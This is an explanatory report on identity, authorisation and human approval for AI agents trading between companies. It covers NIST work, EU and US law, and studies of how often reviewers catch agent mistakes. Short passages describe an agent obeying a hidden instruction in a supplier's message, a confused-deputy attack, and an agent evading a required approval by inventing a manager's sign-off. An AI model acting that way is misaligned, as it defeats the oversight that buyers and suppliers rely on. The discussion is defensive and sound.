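One of their questions is how to "bind agent identity with human identity" so that a person can authorise an agent's action. In the €8,000 order, this would mean linking the purchasing manager, the purchasing agent and order 17 in a way that the supplier can check. Without the link to the manager, the supplier knows only that an agent sent the order. If the link to the order is missing, the manager's approval could be for an earlier purchase.

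They also ask how to ensure non-repudiation, which means that someone who authorised an action can't credibly deny it later. This matters most after a bad purchase. If the manufacturer disputes the €8,000, the supplier needs a record that the agent can't alter and that shows who had the authority to spend the money.

Another question is whether authorisation can change when an agent's situation changes. Booth and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains access to new tools and combines data from several sources. The combination may be more sensitive than any single source, so permission to read each source may not be enough. For example, a purchasing agent that can see both the company's cash position and its stock levels could work out how badly the company needs a delivery, which would be useful to a supplier preparing a quote.

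For answers, they start with existing technology. Besides MCP, OAuth and the login standard OpenID Connect, they list three tools:

- SPIFFE gives a running piece of software its own cryptographic identity, so an agent doesn't have to borrow an employee's.
- SCIM creates, updates and removes accounts across several systems. A company that retires an agent could use it to close all of the agent's accounts.
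- Next Generation Access Control combines a company's access policies in one graph and can update them when something happens. It could apply a lower spending limit as soon as a manager changes it.

These would solve real problems inside the manufacturer, but the supplier benefits only if it can see and trust the result, which the first stage of the project doesn't cover. Booth and colleagues limit that stage to enterprise uses, where a company has more control over its agents and the systems they reach. They exclude "external agents from untrusted sources", though later stages may cover public-facing agents and those of private individuals.

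Their three possible test cases all fit this limit. In the first, agents help employees with calendars, policy documents and decisions. In the second, they analyse security information and respond to threats, and in the third, they develop and release software. An order from an unfamiliar customer's agent would be a much harder test, because the receiving company controls neither the agent nor the system that gave the agent its authority.

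This order is sensible for a laboratory, because a company that can't identify its own agents can't give a supplier reliable information about them. But it also means the first demonstration could succeed without addressing the problem between companies.

Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, has since told a conference that the project would expand beyond enterprise uses to look at consumer-facing ones too, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. A shop that receives an order from a consumer's agent has the same difficulty as our supplier, because neither controls the agent's identity. A solution for the shop could help the supplier too, although a consumer buys on personal authority, while a purchasing manager spends the company's money.

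The NCCoE received around 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments. It has published a summary and now takes comments continuously, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project page still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments".

### What NIST says current standards can't do

In August 2026, the centre published NIST's *Back to the Future*, by Fisher and Galluzzo, the first in a series of posts based on those responses. *Back to the Future* argues that companies deploying agents are repeating old security mistakes that existing standards could prevent. Employees share their own passwords with agents, and developers give agents access keys that work for months and open far more than the task requires. Companies can already replace both with short-lived permissions that cover one task and work with one recipient.

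They are less confident about other parts of the problem. Drawing on their post and the features of the standards it names, the position looks like this:

| Need | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Give an agent its own identity inside a company | SPIFFE and OAuth | Consistent use |
| Limit an agent to one kind of action | Detailed OAuth permissions | Consistent use, and agreement between companies on the fields |
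| Tell a customer's agent from the customer | Early work at the FIDO Alliance | A finished method |
| Carry a shrinking permission through a chain of agents | Drafts such as Transaction Tokens | A finished standard |
| Decide when and how to involve a person | Emerging good practice | Possibly any standard at all |

On the last need, NIST writes that "standards may not exist to govern this challenge". The NIST team that runs the US government's project on agents' identity wrote this after reading hundreds of responses.

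Fisher and Galluzzo also warn companies against relying too much on human approval. They compare the risk to an attack on logins that require a second confirmation by phone. A criminal who has stolen a password sends the victim repeated confirmation requests until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often could train its user to approve without reading, even without an attacker. The approval would then be poor evidence that the user had decided anything.

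The post presents this as an analogy and gives no measurements of how people respond to agents. The analogy is imperfect because the victim of such an attack has no reason to expect a request, while a purchasing manager may be waiting for one. But both can learn that tapping "approve" is the quickest way to get back to what they were doing.

Trade between companies could make the problem worse. Suppose the manufacturer's own rule sends its manager 10 of every 100 orders, and its supplier, which doesn't pay for the manager's time, demands confirmation of 20 others. The manager now has three times as many orders to read, and the supplier has no reason to notice if the manager stops reading them. A shared rule on when a supplier may ask for a review would therefore help buyers as well as suppliers.

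Fisher and Galluzzo mention that an agent could ask for approval less often if a "flight plan" for its actions were approved in advance. A manager could approve a plan to get three quotes, choose the cheapest and order up to €400 of cleaning fluid, instead of approving each step. This resembles AP2's open mandate and has the same weakness: the manager has to notice any mistake before the agent starts.

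They also warn that elicitation, the MCP feature for requesting information from the user, can collect a password, which would let the agent pose as the user. A company has to make sure its software follows MCP's ban on asking for passwords through a form.

### The ten design tenets

NIST published the tenets on 27 October 2026, in a second post, which Booth, Fisher and Galluzzo wrote with Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. The tenets are the starting point for how the centre thinks companies should build identity systems for agents, for both enterprise and consumer uses.

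According to Biometric Update, the tenets treat every agent as having its own identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. The company should keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't change and that shows any tampering.

The outlet summarises NIST's position on human involvement as "bring humans in when the stakes rise". The wording is the journalist's, not NIST's, so a contract shouldn't present it as NIST's requirement. It would also make a poor contract term. In the €8,000 credit order, the supplier has more at stake than the manufacturer, so both companies could follow the principle and only the supplier would ask a person.

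The tenets allow for such differences by letting organisations apply them according to the risk of the transaction, the setting in which the agent works, and the data, tools and skills it can use. This flexibility makes sense for advice meant for both hospitals and haulage companies, but it leaves the buyer and seller in an order without a common trigger for human review.

One tenet is more directly useful for trade. NIST writes that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and wants companies to separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. If the purchasing agent reads a hidden instruction in a supplier's message and attempts a €50,000 order, a separate system with fixed rules should refuse it, even if the agent has concluded that the order is a good idea.

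That separation doesn't stop every misuse. NIST would combine several tenets against the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks an agent into misusing a genuine permission. The agent should act under authority delegated for the task, with the fewest permissions it needs, and access should be decided by a system that always gives the same answer to the same request. A supplier that asks a customer about only one of these protections may therefore get a reassuring answer and still be at risk.

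NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't satisfy every tenet. The centre plans demonstrations for enterprises and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example systems, instructions for building them and lessons from its laboratory. The guide will show that at least one combination of commercial products works. Two companies could copy the example but would still have to set their own amounts and decide whose approval counts.

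### When an agent gets around a required approval

An approval rule should also cover what happens when an agent evades it. In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, wrote guidance that introduces the term "SI control incident". The term refers to an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine limits or safeguards the operator set to define the task or keep people in control.

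If the sales agent invented the credit manager's approval to complete a sale, that could be a control incident. An order for the wrong fluid probably would not be, because a misunderstanding doesn't undermine a safeguard. The definition also excludes actions that an attacker directed, such as skipping the credit check because a malicious customer tricked the agent, even though the supplier would suffer the same loss.

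The guidance recommends ten voluntary practices, including coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents over long tasks, but the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A manufacturer and a supplier could likewise use their contract to require each other to report any agent that evades a required approval. This duty should cover evasions caused by attacks, because the other company needs to stop a delivery whatever the cause.

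### Work at the IETF and W3C

The IETF does most of its work in groups with a charter, a written scope that its leadership approves. But anyone can submit a draft, and submission doesn't imply IETF support. The file name of a draft that a group has adopted begins with "draft-ietf", while an individual's draft normally has the author's surname in place of "ietf". The proposals from McGuinness and Zehavi on delegation and refusals began as individual drafts. Adoption by a group gives a draft more weight, but the group can still change or abandon it.

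WIMSE, a chartered group, works on identities for software that runs across several systems. The OAuth group does most of the work on permissions. Two OAuth group drafts, both on NIST's list of emerging specifications for agents, show that "crossing systems" can mean something narrower than trade between parties with no existing relationship.

The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets an employee's program reach another vendor's application through the employer's login system. If the manufacturer's staff use that system to log in to an online catalogue, the purchasing agent can ask the system for a signed grant and present the grant to the catalogue to get access. The system issues the grant only if the employer's policy allows it, so the employee doesn't have to approve access on a consent screen.

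This gives the manufacturer central control over which applications its agents can reach, and it requires fewer human approvals. But it works only if the other application already trusts the manufacturer's login system. A supplier that the agent has just found through a web search does not.

Transaction Tokens keep the details of a request intact as it passes through a chain of systems. They are mainly for use within one trust domain, such as the manufacturer's own ordering, stock and payment systems, so the supplier is outside the chain. The manufacturer could record in the token that a manager had approved order 17, and its payment system could check for that approval. The draft leaves the manufacturer to decide which orders need approval.

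The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, hosts community groups on agents, including the AI Agent Protocol Community Group. Anyone can join these groups and help write their reports, but the reports aren't W3C standards. W3C calls its finished standards "Recommendations". The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, uses the same word for its technical standards, which are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. A supplier therefore needs to know which body issued a "recommendation" on agents, and through what process, to tell whether it is advice or a standard.

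### Guidance on human oversight

Formal standards on AI management mostly concern how a company runs its own systems. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can certify that a company has a process for assessing AI risks and choosing controls. One certified manufacturer could let its agent spend up to €1,000 without human review and another up to €100,000, so a supplier can't tell from the certificate whether a person reviewed an order.

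ISO/IEC 42105 addresses human oversight more directly. Because it is guidance, it can help a company design a review, but another company can't demand conformity with it as it can with a message format. The European draft prEN 18229-1 could have more legal effect, because companies that follow a standard the EU has formally accepted are presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. A company relying on it would first need to check that the "pr", which marks a draft, has gone from the title and that the EU has accepted the standard for this purpose. The AI Act's duties apply only to certain systems and companies, and an agent that buys solvent isn't high-risk merely because the solvent is dangerous.

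Singapore's framework gives the most practical advice on when to stop an agent. IMDA recommends that companies define checkpoints that need human approval, and suggests four kinds of action:

- High-stakes actions, such as a final decision in a sensitive field.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data.
- Unusual behaviour, such as an agent using a system outside its normal work.
- Actions that the user has asked to approve.

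In the solvent order, the supplier could treat credit for a new customer as high-stakes, and the haulier could treat hazardous cargo the same way. For the manufacturer, a purchase within the normal limit might not fit any of the four. Each company would get a sensible result from the framework but would need another way to tell the others, because IMDA wrote the framework for organisations that deploy agents and didn't define a message for the counterparty.

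### Industry standards or an official baseline

NIST wants industry to lead, with good reason. Companies that build agents are the first to learn which controls fail, and they can change a protocol within months. The EU's payment rules took far longer and cover a much narrower act than ordering goods. A government that set an approval threshold now would be guessing, and could force companies to review orders that agents handle well.

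Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* describes a trial by two competitors, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone, in which AI turns contract terms into network access rules. Before a new rule takes effect, the system tests it without applying it, and a person must approve any high-risk change to identities. The companies then introduce the rule gradually. They also feed the system conflicting or incomplete data to find weaknesses in its decisions.

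A manager at Vodafone says that an agent can finish in a day what takes an engineer several weeks, but this is a participant's claim about a proof of concept. The trial is better evidence that two rivals can agree on where a person should intervene. They reached that agreement in a project they designed together, under an industry association's standards. A manufacturer and a supplier whose agents have just found each other have no jointly designed project or industry association's standards to work from.

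The companies that write the protocols may also want different things from the companies that bear the losses. A firm that sells purchasing agents gains when its product completes more orders without interruption, but if an order goes wrong, the buyer and the supplier have to argue over who pays. In European card payments, a public rule made whoever decided to skip a check pay for the resulting fraud. An industry standard could do the same through contracts, but the firms writing it would have to accept a cost they can now leave to others.

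Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, supports the industry's work on evidence but thinks trust will need regulation in the long term. At the conference where Galluzzo spoke, she said that buyers' legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules, according to Biometric Update. Those rules don't cover an order on 30 days' credit, because no card is involved.

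Industry wants part of the answer to come from government. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) reports that many companies that replied to NIST's separate request on agent security want every agent to have its own verifiable identity, limited authority and a way to revoke that authority at machine speed. They broadly agree that NIST's existing digital identity guidance is the right foundation but is incomplete for agents. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions also want records that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did.

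Galluzzo says more respondents want to adapt existing standards than want new ones. He also says that standards are normally much more mature when his centre starts a project like this. That weakens the case for an official technical standard today, because NIST would have to choose between approaches that companies have barely tested.

There is still a case for a small official baseline. NIST is looking for baseline requirements for trust in agents, beginning with how to identify an agent, distinguish it from a person and establish who delegated authority to it. Approval could be a fourth requirement. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of iProov, told the same conference that an agent can show a valid login without anyone having verified what its user wanted it to do. His company has an interest in the problem because it sells identity checks, but the €8,000 order does have this weakness.

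A baseline could define what a company must be able to show before it tells another that "a person approved this order": which company the person represents, which terms they saw, when they decided, and whether they had authority to decide. Industry could then write the message formats, and each company could keep its own limits on order amounts. "Approved" would mean the same thing to a manufacturer and a supplier that had never dealt with each other. Companies competing to sell agents have so far had little reason to arrange this.

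The cost would fall unevenly. A large manufacturer could add these details to its ordering system once and use them for every supplier, while a haulier with three lorries might have to buy new software to read them. A voluntary baseline would let the haulier wait, but NIST couldn't require the manufacturer to follow it either. Large buyers, insurers or trading platforms could still require it in their contracts.

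## What does the law require when an action passes through several companies?

When an agent acts without human review, the legal questions are whether the law required a person to take part and who has to honour the result. Neither the EU's AI Act nor its data protection law requires human approval for an ordinary order between two companies, and the buyer usually has to pay for what its agent ordered. The stricter rules protect individuals, such as credit applicants or employees facing dismissal.

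The manufacturer wants to buy €8,000 of cleaning fluid from the supplier on 30 days' credit, and a self-employed cleaner wants €800 of the same fluid on the same terms. The cleaner's order is more heavily regulated, even though it is smaller, because the supplier is judging a person's ability to pay rather than a company's.

### What human oversight must make possible

The AI Act's duties on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. They also include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing individuals' creditworthiness and deciding whom to hire or dismiss. A sales agent that decides whether the cleaner gets credit is therefore probably high-risk, but an agent that assesses only companies isn't, unless it falls under another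 entry.

Article 14 sets out what a high-risk system must allow people to do. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
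- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt

None of this requires a person to approve each action. The sales agent could accept or refuse the cleaner within seconds, as long as suitable people can monitor it and step in. Article 14 requires prior confirmation only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

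The provider's instructions for the system can still make human approval compulsory. Oversight has to match the system's risks and autonomy, and the provider may leave some of the measures to the company that uses the system. If the instructions require a person to approve every refusal of credit, Article 26 obliges the supplier to comply. However, the Act doesn't define a standard message for telling the cleaner's agent about this requirement.

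A company can reverse an output only within its own boundary, so the supplier's credit manager can overturn a refusal to the cleaner but can't undo a lorry booking without the haulier.

### How the AI Act divides the duties

The Act's "provider" develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The "deployer", here the company deploying the agent, uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with enough competence, training, authority and support, which rules out a junior clerk who isn't allowed to overrule the agent.

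| Company | Main duties for a high-risk credit agent |
|---|---|
| The software firm that sells the agent (provider) | Design it for human oversight and write the instructions |
| The supplier that uses it to judge the cleaner (deployer) | Follow the instructions, appoint overseers, monitor the agent, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the cleaner about its use |
| The firm that supplies the agent's language model | Agree in writing with the provider on the information, access and help the provider needs |
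| The haulier that receives a booking from the agent | None under these articles merely because it received the booking |

The last row shows the Act's main limit for trade between agents. Its "value chain" runs from the software's maker to its user, whereas an order passes from buyer to supplier to haulier. The Act therefore sets out in detail what the model's maker owes the software firm, but it doesn't require the supplier to tell the haulier whether a person approved the sale.

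A company can also become a provider without building anything. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, if the supplier buys an agent for answering product questions and uses it to make credit decisions about individuals, the supplier takes over the provider's duties, including designing the system for oversight.

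The software firm must normally help the supplier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, states that this help can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the firm has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Firms that sell general-purpose agents have an obvious reason to include this restriction in their terms, and the supplier would then have to prove the agent's safety with little help.

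The same regulation allows fines for breaching these duties to cooperate. It exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose AI models, from the requirement for a written agreement.

It also postpones the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 14, 25 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The amendments didn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

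For most companies, the rules do not apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date until its design changes significantly. Developers often replace an agent's underlying language model, so whether older agents stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat that as a significant change.

### When a score is already a decision

Data protection law already applies to the cleaner's case. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It permits such a decision in three situations:

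- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The cleaner can therefore ask for a human to intervene after a refusal, but the company doesn't have to have anyone look at the application beforehand.

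It is less obvious which company makes the decision when one produces a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice answered this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong.

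SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it called the detailed factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. When the data protection authority declined to intervene, she went to a German court, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court worked through the three conditions in Article 22:

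1. There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a person's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's automated scoring met this condition because it was profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, so the score affected the applicant significantly.

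SCHUFA's score is therefore itself a decision whenever a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, so the applicant doesn't have to object first.

The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If the bank alone had been treated as making a decision, SCHUFA could have withheld the logic behind the score, and the bank couldn't have explained it because it generally didn't know it. Two companies could then have avoided Article 22 by splitting the work. The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the judgment extended the article to service providers that generate such scores.

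### How far the SCHUFA reasoning reaches

Suppose the supplier's sales agent asks a credit agency's agent about 100 self-employed customers. The agency's agent advises refusing 40 of them, and the sales agent refuses 39 of those 40. The agency has probably made automated decisions about those people, even though it was not the seller. If the sales agent had rejected the advice in 15 of the 40 cases, it would be much less clear whether the agency had made the decisions, because the Court set no percentage for "strongly".

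Adding a person at the supplier might not change this. If the credit manager signs every refusal but almost always follows the agency's advice, the advice still largely determines the outcome. The Court looked at how much the lender relied on the score, and its answer didn't depend on whether a bank employee took the final step. An agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore needs customers who actually weigh other evidence.

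The judgment also helps to show which company must provide a person to intervene. Article 22 requires human intervention by the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The agency is the controller for the score. The supplier's credit manager can approve credit for the cleaner despite a bad score, but only the agency's staff can explain or correct the score. The supplier may also have duties under Article 22, because the judgment doesn't exempt it.

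The reasoning doesn't extend to most orders between companies. If the agency advises against giving the manufacturer credit, Article 22 doesn't apply, because the manufacturer isn't a natural person. An order from the purchasing agent may largely determine which lorry the haulier sends, but it involves no evaluation of a person. The judgment concerns duties under data protection law, so it doesn't decide who pays for an unwanted delivery.

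Companies could still apply the Court's reasoning by contract. The Court placed the duty on the company that had the information needed to explain the result. If the manufacturer's agent tells the haulier that a load is safe, the manufacturer is likewise best placed to show how the agent reached that conclusion, and the contract could require it to do so.

### California's rule on dismissals

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, would prohibit employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. A person would have to make the final decision with corroborating evidence, according to the California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026). The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in September 2026 and would apply from 1 July 2027 if he signed it. He had vetoed a broader version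 the year before, citing the burden of its notice requirements.

The bill also covers employers that rely primarily, but not solely, on a system. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) lists human review, notices to workers and access to data among the requirements in that case.

Suppose a trucking company in California uses another company's software to rate its drivers, and the software recommends dismissing one for late deliveries. A manager who only read the recommendation and clicked "agree" would have no corroborating evidence. The manager might find some in the delivery records, or discover that the supplier of the goods had loaded the truck late each time.

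SB 947 places this duty on the employer, the last company in the chain, whereas the SCHUFA judgment applies to the company that produced the score. But an employer may not understand the software's rating, and a software company doesn't know what else the employer considered. The corroboration rule addresses the employer's problem better than requiring only human approval, because it makes the manager look beyond the rating.

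### Does an order that nobody reviewed bind the buyer?

A company usually can't get out of an order just because nobody looked at it. Two model texts address this directly. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999 is a template for state laws, and every US state except New York has enacted it. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it, and a country may change or omit parts of it.

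| Issue | UETA, sections 10 and 14 | UNCITRAL Model Law |
|---|---|---|
| Can two agents make a contract alone? | Yes, even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions or the terms | Yes. The lack of human review is not enough to invalidate a contract |
| Whose action is it? | These sections don't settle this, but UETA's official comments treat the software as a tool of the person using it | The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose |
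| What if the agent does something unexpected? | No special rule, so general contract law applies | Surprise alone doesn't release the user, but the other side can't always rely on the action |
| What about errors? | Section 10 gives rules for agreed checks and for individuals' mistakes, and leaves the rest to other law | Largely left to other law |

Under the Model Law's rule on unexpected actions, the other side can't rely on an agent's action if the agent's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

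Section 10 of UETA, by contrast, covers companies that have agreed to each check orders for transmission errors. Suppose an order for 12 drums arrives as 120. The buyer can avoid the effect of the altered order if it carried out its check and the supplier skipped one that would have revealed the error.

Section 10 also protects an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with another party's agent. If the cleaner types 20 drums instead of two, and the supplier's agent gives no chance to prevent or correct the error, the cleaner can undo the order. To do so, the cleaner must tell the supplier promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the drums, and not have used or benefited from them. A supplier can avoid such disputes by showing the quantity and price and asking the customer to confirm them.

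### A limit that the supplier could not see

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to €10,000 per order but agrees to buy solvent for €12,000. The manufacturer keeps the limit in its own system, and the price is normal for the quantity. The supplier ships the solvent, and the manufacturer refuses to pay because the agent exceeded its limit.

If UETA applied, section 14 would defeat the argument that no person had reviewed the order. Section 10 wouldn't help the manufacturer much either. Its agent's message arrived exactly as sent, so there was no transmission error, and the agent isn't an individual who made a typing mistake. That leaves the general law of mistake, under which a buyer has a much stronger case if the seller knew or had reason to know that something was wrong, but the supplier had no such reason.

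A court might also compare the AI agent with an employee who places orders. An employer that gives an employee apparent authority to order usually can't refuse an order by citing a secret limit if the supplier reasonably believed the employee could place it. The comparison is imperfect because software isn't an agent in the legal sense, but it leads to the same result.

Under the Model Law, the order would count as the manufacturer's own action, because the manufacturer uses the agent to buy goods. The manufacturer might argue that it couldn't have expected the agent to ignore a limit. Even if a court accepted this, the supplier could still rely on the order, because it couldn't have known about the limit. The manufacturer would probably have to pay under both texts.

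The result changes if the supplier should have suspected an error, for example because the agent offered €120,000 for drums that normally cost €12,000. The manufacturer could then invoke the Model Law's rule on unexpected actions or, under UETA, the law of mistake. It would also have a better defence if it had told the supplier about the limit, although disclosing the limit encourages higher quotes.

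### What the companies can settle in advance

A contract can largely remove this choice by specifying what makes an order binding. The manufacturer and the supplier could agree that an order binds the manufacturer only if the manufacturer's server has issued a signed token for the order's exact terms. The server would not issue a token for the €12,000 order, so the supplier would know not to ship, and the contract wouldn't have to mention the €10,000 limit.

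The contract could also settle several other points:

- If the server issues a token because someone entered the wrong limit, the manufacturer has to honour the order.
- If the supplier ships without a token, it bears the cost of taking the goods back.
- A sale on credit doesn't bind the supplier until its own credit manager has approved the terms.
- Either company may cancel within 24 hours, and the supplier won't ship before then.
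- Each company keeps its agent's logs and produces the relevant ones in a dispute.

The second point follows the card-payment rule that whoever skips a check pays for the loss. The Model Law supports this kind of contract by letting the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose action counts, and UETA lets parties change most of its rules by agreement.

Companies that have just met through a web search have no such contract. The manufacturer's agent could still state in its first message that orders bind the manufacturer only if they carry a token from its server. The supplier would then find it much harder to claim that it had reasonably relied on an order without one, though the notice's effect depends on the applicable national law.

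### What they cannot waive

Some rules protect people who aren't parties to the contract. The credit agency and the supplier can't waive the cleaner's Article 22 rights by contract. The cleaner can explicitly consent to an automated decision, but still keeps the right to human intervention. Similarly, a haulier and its software company couldn't agree to drop the human decision that SB 947 would require for dismissals.

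When a company puts its name on an existing high-risk system, Article 25 of the AI Act allows a contract to allocate the provider's obligations differently. The article contains no such wording for a company that substantially modifies a system. That company can pay another firm to do the work and agree on who reimburses a loss, but the contract can't make someone else the provider for regulatory purposes.

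UETA also makes part of section 10 compulsory. A supplier's terms can't remove an individual's right to undo an uncorrected mistake, and companies can't contract out of the rule that leaves other errors to general law. The companies can still divide the risk of mistakes as far as general law allows.

A contract between two companies doesn't bind a third. Suppose the manufacturer's agent books a lorry before its server refuses the token for the solvent. The manufacturer owes the supplier nothing, but the haulier never agreed to the token rule, so it can still claim payment for the lorry. To prevent this, the manufacturer needs the same condition in its contract with the haulier, or all three companies need to sign one agreement.

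## Does human review catch mistakes, and what can be used beside it?

Reviewers catch some of an agent's mistakes, but in three controlled studies from 2026 they let through between 40% and 86% of the defects or actions they should have stopped. None of the studies involved orders between companies, so they don't show how often a credit manager would miss a bad order. But they suggest that a contract clause requiring "a person's approval" may protect the companies much less than they expect, and that the companies need other controls beside it.

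### How often people approve

An approval rate measures how often reviewers say yes, not how often they notice a mistake. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 and someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100, so their approval rates are almost the same.

Much of the data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a period when, by default, users had to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, users did so in more than 40%.

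Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. The reasons for interrupting only partly support this conclusion. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

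Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic used its own model to make both estimates from limited context, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. An order to a supplier could easily count as irreversible, since Anthropic counts even an email to a customer as such.

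By August, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when the agent presented a plan for a whole piece of work, users rejected it 39% of the time. People may read a plan more carefully than a single command, or plans may give them more to disagree with.

Smaller studies suggest that people give many approvals without careful thought. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. So a supplier shouldn't treat a manager's 200 earlier approvals as evidence that the manager trusts the purchasing agent.

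*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect (some reports fit both descriptions). A purchasing manager would have the same difficulty with a prompt that read "Allow place_order?" and left out the price.

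### How often reviewers notice a mistake

To measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, researchers have to plant some and count how many the reviewers find. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers in a coding environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

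An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped 6 that the check allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

There are good reasons not to apply this result directly to purchasing. Anthropic was justifying its decision to make the automated check the default in its own product. The testers were not protecting their own code or money. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same test.

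The fall from 17% to 5% is still useful evidence, because NIST's August warning about "consent fatigue" included no measurements. Anthropic's figures don't fully isolate the effect of fatigue, though, since testers who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested a kind of mistake that is harder to catch. The study asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of them, the agent's code passed the checks provided but contained a defect. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

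Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have revealed little. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of that difference may be time spent fixing it.

Skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six members. A recent failure may also have made participants more alert. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

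The third study is closer to ordinary purchasing. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the task required, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions.

People who approved every action separately blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive actions. Another group, which first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, blocked only about 40% (97 of 245). It had set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask", but when the agent asked about an excessive action, people approved it two-thirds of the time. Similarly, a rule that sends orders above €10,000 to a manager only postpones the decision, and the manager may still decide badly.

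Some of Yan's participants may have been happy with the extra actions. For example, 30 of the 34 people who approved every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited more people for the standing-rules group after the original random assignment, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable.

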